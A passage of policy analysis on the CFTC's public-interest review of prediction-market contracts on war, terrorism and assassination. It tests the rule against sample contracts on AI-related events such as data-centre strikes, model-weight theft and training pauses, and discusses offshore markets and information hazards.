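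The exchange can ask for or agree to an extension. If the Commission issues no order by the end of the review period, the contract can stay open. Under the 2011 regulation, the Commission had to approve or reject the contract once it began a review. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found a similar default in the June proposal.

Bets on attacks can cover a much shorter period than this review takes. If an exchange opened a contract on 1 October that covered attacks until the end of the month, that period would end before anyone had to recommend a decision. Under the 2011 regulation, the Commission had to ask the exchange to suspend trading during the investigation. But KPMG's *Prediction Markets* warned that under the June proposal people could still trade a contract before the Commission found it contrary to the public interest.

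The ten-day limit could also cause trouble. Polymarket's 2026 contract on a nuclear explosion had probably been open for months before the public noticed it. If an exchange quietly listed a similar contract and the Commission missed it for ten days, a strict reading of the limit would prevent a review. The Commission could still act against the exchange for falsely certifying that the contract complied with the law, but it would have to find some other fault in the contract.

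### How the Commission judges the public interest

Regulation 40.11 and its new Appendix F govern the decision. According to EconoTimes, the Commission will weigh a contract's usefulness for hedging (offsetting a possible loss) and for discovering prices against the risks of manipulation, disputed settlements and misuse of confidential information, and against the strain on the exchange's supervision. It can therefore allow a useful contract despite some risk.

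A company that rents computers in a data centre might want to hedge with a contract that pays if a military strike hits the centre. But soldiers could use the same contract to bet on their own missions, and a false report of a strike could trigger payment.

Lofchie reports in *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* that the Commission's June proposal described contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as highly likely to be contrary to the public interest. In the final rule, the Commission says it expects to make that finding in "the overwhelming majority of cases" when it reviews a contract that settles directly on one of these subjects. The new wording sounds slightly firmer but still allows exceptions.

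One reason the Commission gave in the proposal is that contracts on war and terrorism could lead to violence by creating an incentive to cause harm, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets*. The Commission also thought that people with special knowledge of such events have a public duty to tell the authorities. In its example, a private terrorism expert who discovers messages about an assassination plot should report the plot rather than trade on it.

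This is a good answer to the people who defended the Policy Analysis Market as a way to buy information about attacks. But a duty to report does nothing about attackers, who would not report themselves. To address attackers, the Commission has to rely on its argument about violence, which the Dortmund bombing supports.

### Five sample contracts

The next table applies the rule to five contracts an exchange might want to offer. The Commission has not ruled on any of them.

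| The contract pays if | Listed activity | Likely result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state strikes a data centre | War | Prohibited | Clear subject, near-certain result |
| Someone steals an AI company's model weights | Unlawful activity | Depends on the wording | Clear subject, result is inference |
| Someone uses AI in a biological attack | Terrorism, unlawful activity or war | Prohibited | Clear subject, near-certain result |
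| An AI model passes a virology test | None | Allowed | Clear under the special rule |
| An AI company pauses training | None | Allowed | Clear under the special rule |

An exchange might argue that one strike on a data centre is not a war. The Commission is unlikely to accept that argument, and Lincoln's letter lists military operations among the things the law should prohibit.

The theft of model weights is the hardest case. Theft is a crime, so the contract is on the list, but the Commission's expectation about the "overwhelming majority" covers only terrorism, assassination and war, so the result would depend on the factors. An insurer could use the contract to hedge, but the company's security staff would know about a theft long before other traders and might keep it secret until after the deadline. A contract on one company in one week would therefore probably fail, while one on whether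 any of the five largest companies will confirm a theft within three years has a better chance.

The word "confirm" also makes it unclear whether the contract involves a crime. Payment would depend on an announcement, which is lawful, so the exchange could argue that the contract does not involve one. The Commission could reply that a company can truthfully confirm a theft only if someone has committed one. The question will stay unsettled until an exchange tries to list such a contract.

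A deliberate biological attack is on the list whatever tools the attacker used, including AI. A contract that mentions AI is harder to settle, though, because investigators might take years to learn what the attacker had asked a model. A contract on the number of deaths in an epidemic from any cause would probably be outside the list.

Passing a test and pausing training are lawful, so an exchange could offer contracts on both without a review under the special rule. It would still have to deal with manipulation, because a few people at one company decide whether to pause and could make money from the decision.

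The Commission faced a similar problem in June 2010, when it approved contracts on films' box-office takings. Anyone who held a large position and controlled a film's release date, marketing budget or number of screens had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Studios that traded needed internal barriers between their staff, and employees who compiled the box-office figures could not trade at all. These conditions were never tested, because Congress banned the contracts a month later, before trading began. Similar conditions would suit a contract on a training pause.

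### Objections from exchanges and from their critics

Exchanges have long wanted traders to decide which contracts are useful. Clayton Yeutter of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange argued for this before Congress in 1982. The CFTC recounts that an advisory committee had made a similar case to it in 1976. The committee thought that an actively traded contract would normally help the economy, and that a new contract without merit would attract no traders. This approach works well for wheat or interest rates but badly for attacks, because the contract that attracts the most money also offers an attacker the largest profit.

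In an April 2026 letter, CME Group, which now runs the Chicago exchange, argued more narrowly that the statute requires two steps before a prohibition, the same two that opponents of the 2024 ban had emphasised. The Commission agreed, though it counts three steps because it first checks that the product is an event contract. Exchanges therefore avoided an automatic ban, but they may still spend money preparing a contract that the Commission later prohibits.

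Critics of these markets argue that some subjects should never reach a case-by-case review. In its comment on an earlier proposal, the non-profit Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy described a contract on whether "Leader X" will be assassinated as morally repugnant, even though some investors might profit. It also argued that traders can check wheat contracts against reliable prices from the sale of real wheat, but have nothing comparable for assassinations. PYMNTS reports that Senator Chris Murphy has announced plans for a law against war-related trades. Such a law would take the decision on whether to allow those trades away from the Commission.

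The best argument for allowing an exception is that some businesses have a real loss to hedge. Lincoln's letter accepts this argument for contracts that help people manage "real economic exposure". But a business can often buy insurance, which pays only people who have suffered a loss, so a stranger has no reason to cause one. Insurers frequently exclude war, which leaves some businesses with an unmet need. A contract open to the public is still a poor way to meet that need, because most of the people who could buy it would lose nothing in an attack.

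### Markets and questions outside the rule

The special rule applies only to exchanges registered with the Commission. A market that offers event contracts to the American public must register, so an offshore site that serves Americans without registering breaks a different part of the law. A site that keeps Americans out can list whatever its own government permits. Polymarket's international site, which the special rule does not cover, took bets on the Iran war.

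The Commission's staff has said it will not recommend action against two small non-profit markets: the Iowa Electronic Markets, which a university runs for teaching and research, and PredictIt. In return, both limit how much each trader can risk. Even with these low stakes, PredictIt's terms exclude contracts on war, terrorism and assassination.

The rule does not seem to cover play-money sites. The Act's definition of a swap, the legal category for many event contracts, covers agreements under which a purchase, sale, payment or delivery depends on an event with possible economic consequences. On a site like Manifold, where people mostly trade with play money, no real payment depends on the result.

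Prediction polls are probably outside it too, because forecasters buy nothing and risk no money. This is slightly less certain for polls with cash prizes for accuracy, because the payments depend on events. An organiser can avoid this uncertainty by paying every forecaster a flat fee.

The Commission's factors also leave out information hazards. They cover traders who misuse secrets, but not readers who learn something dangerous from the question or the price. The special rule would not apply to a contract on which pathogen a panel of scientists will rank as the most dangerous, because publishing a ranking is lawful. Yet Karger and colleagues thought a public contest on almost the same question would be reckless. By contrast, the Commission would almost certainly prohibit a contract on whether terrorists will cause an epidemic by 2030, even though an attacker would learn very little from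 the probability alone.

The Commission counts usefulness for price discovery in a contract's favour and subtracts nothing if the price is also useful to an attacker. In terms of the earlier threshold, it counts the benefit of publication, B, but only the part of the loss, L, that comes from trading.

A review can draw attention to a hazardous question. The 2011 regulation required the Commission to post a notice on its website whenever it intended to review a contract, so anyone looking for dangerous ideas could have seen which questions worried the government.
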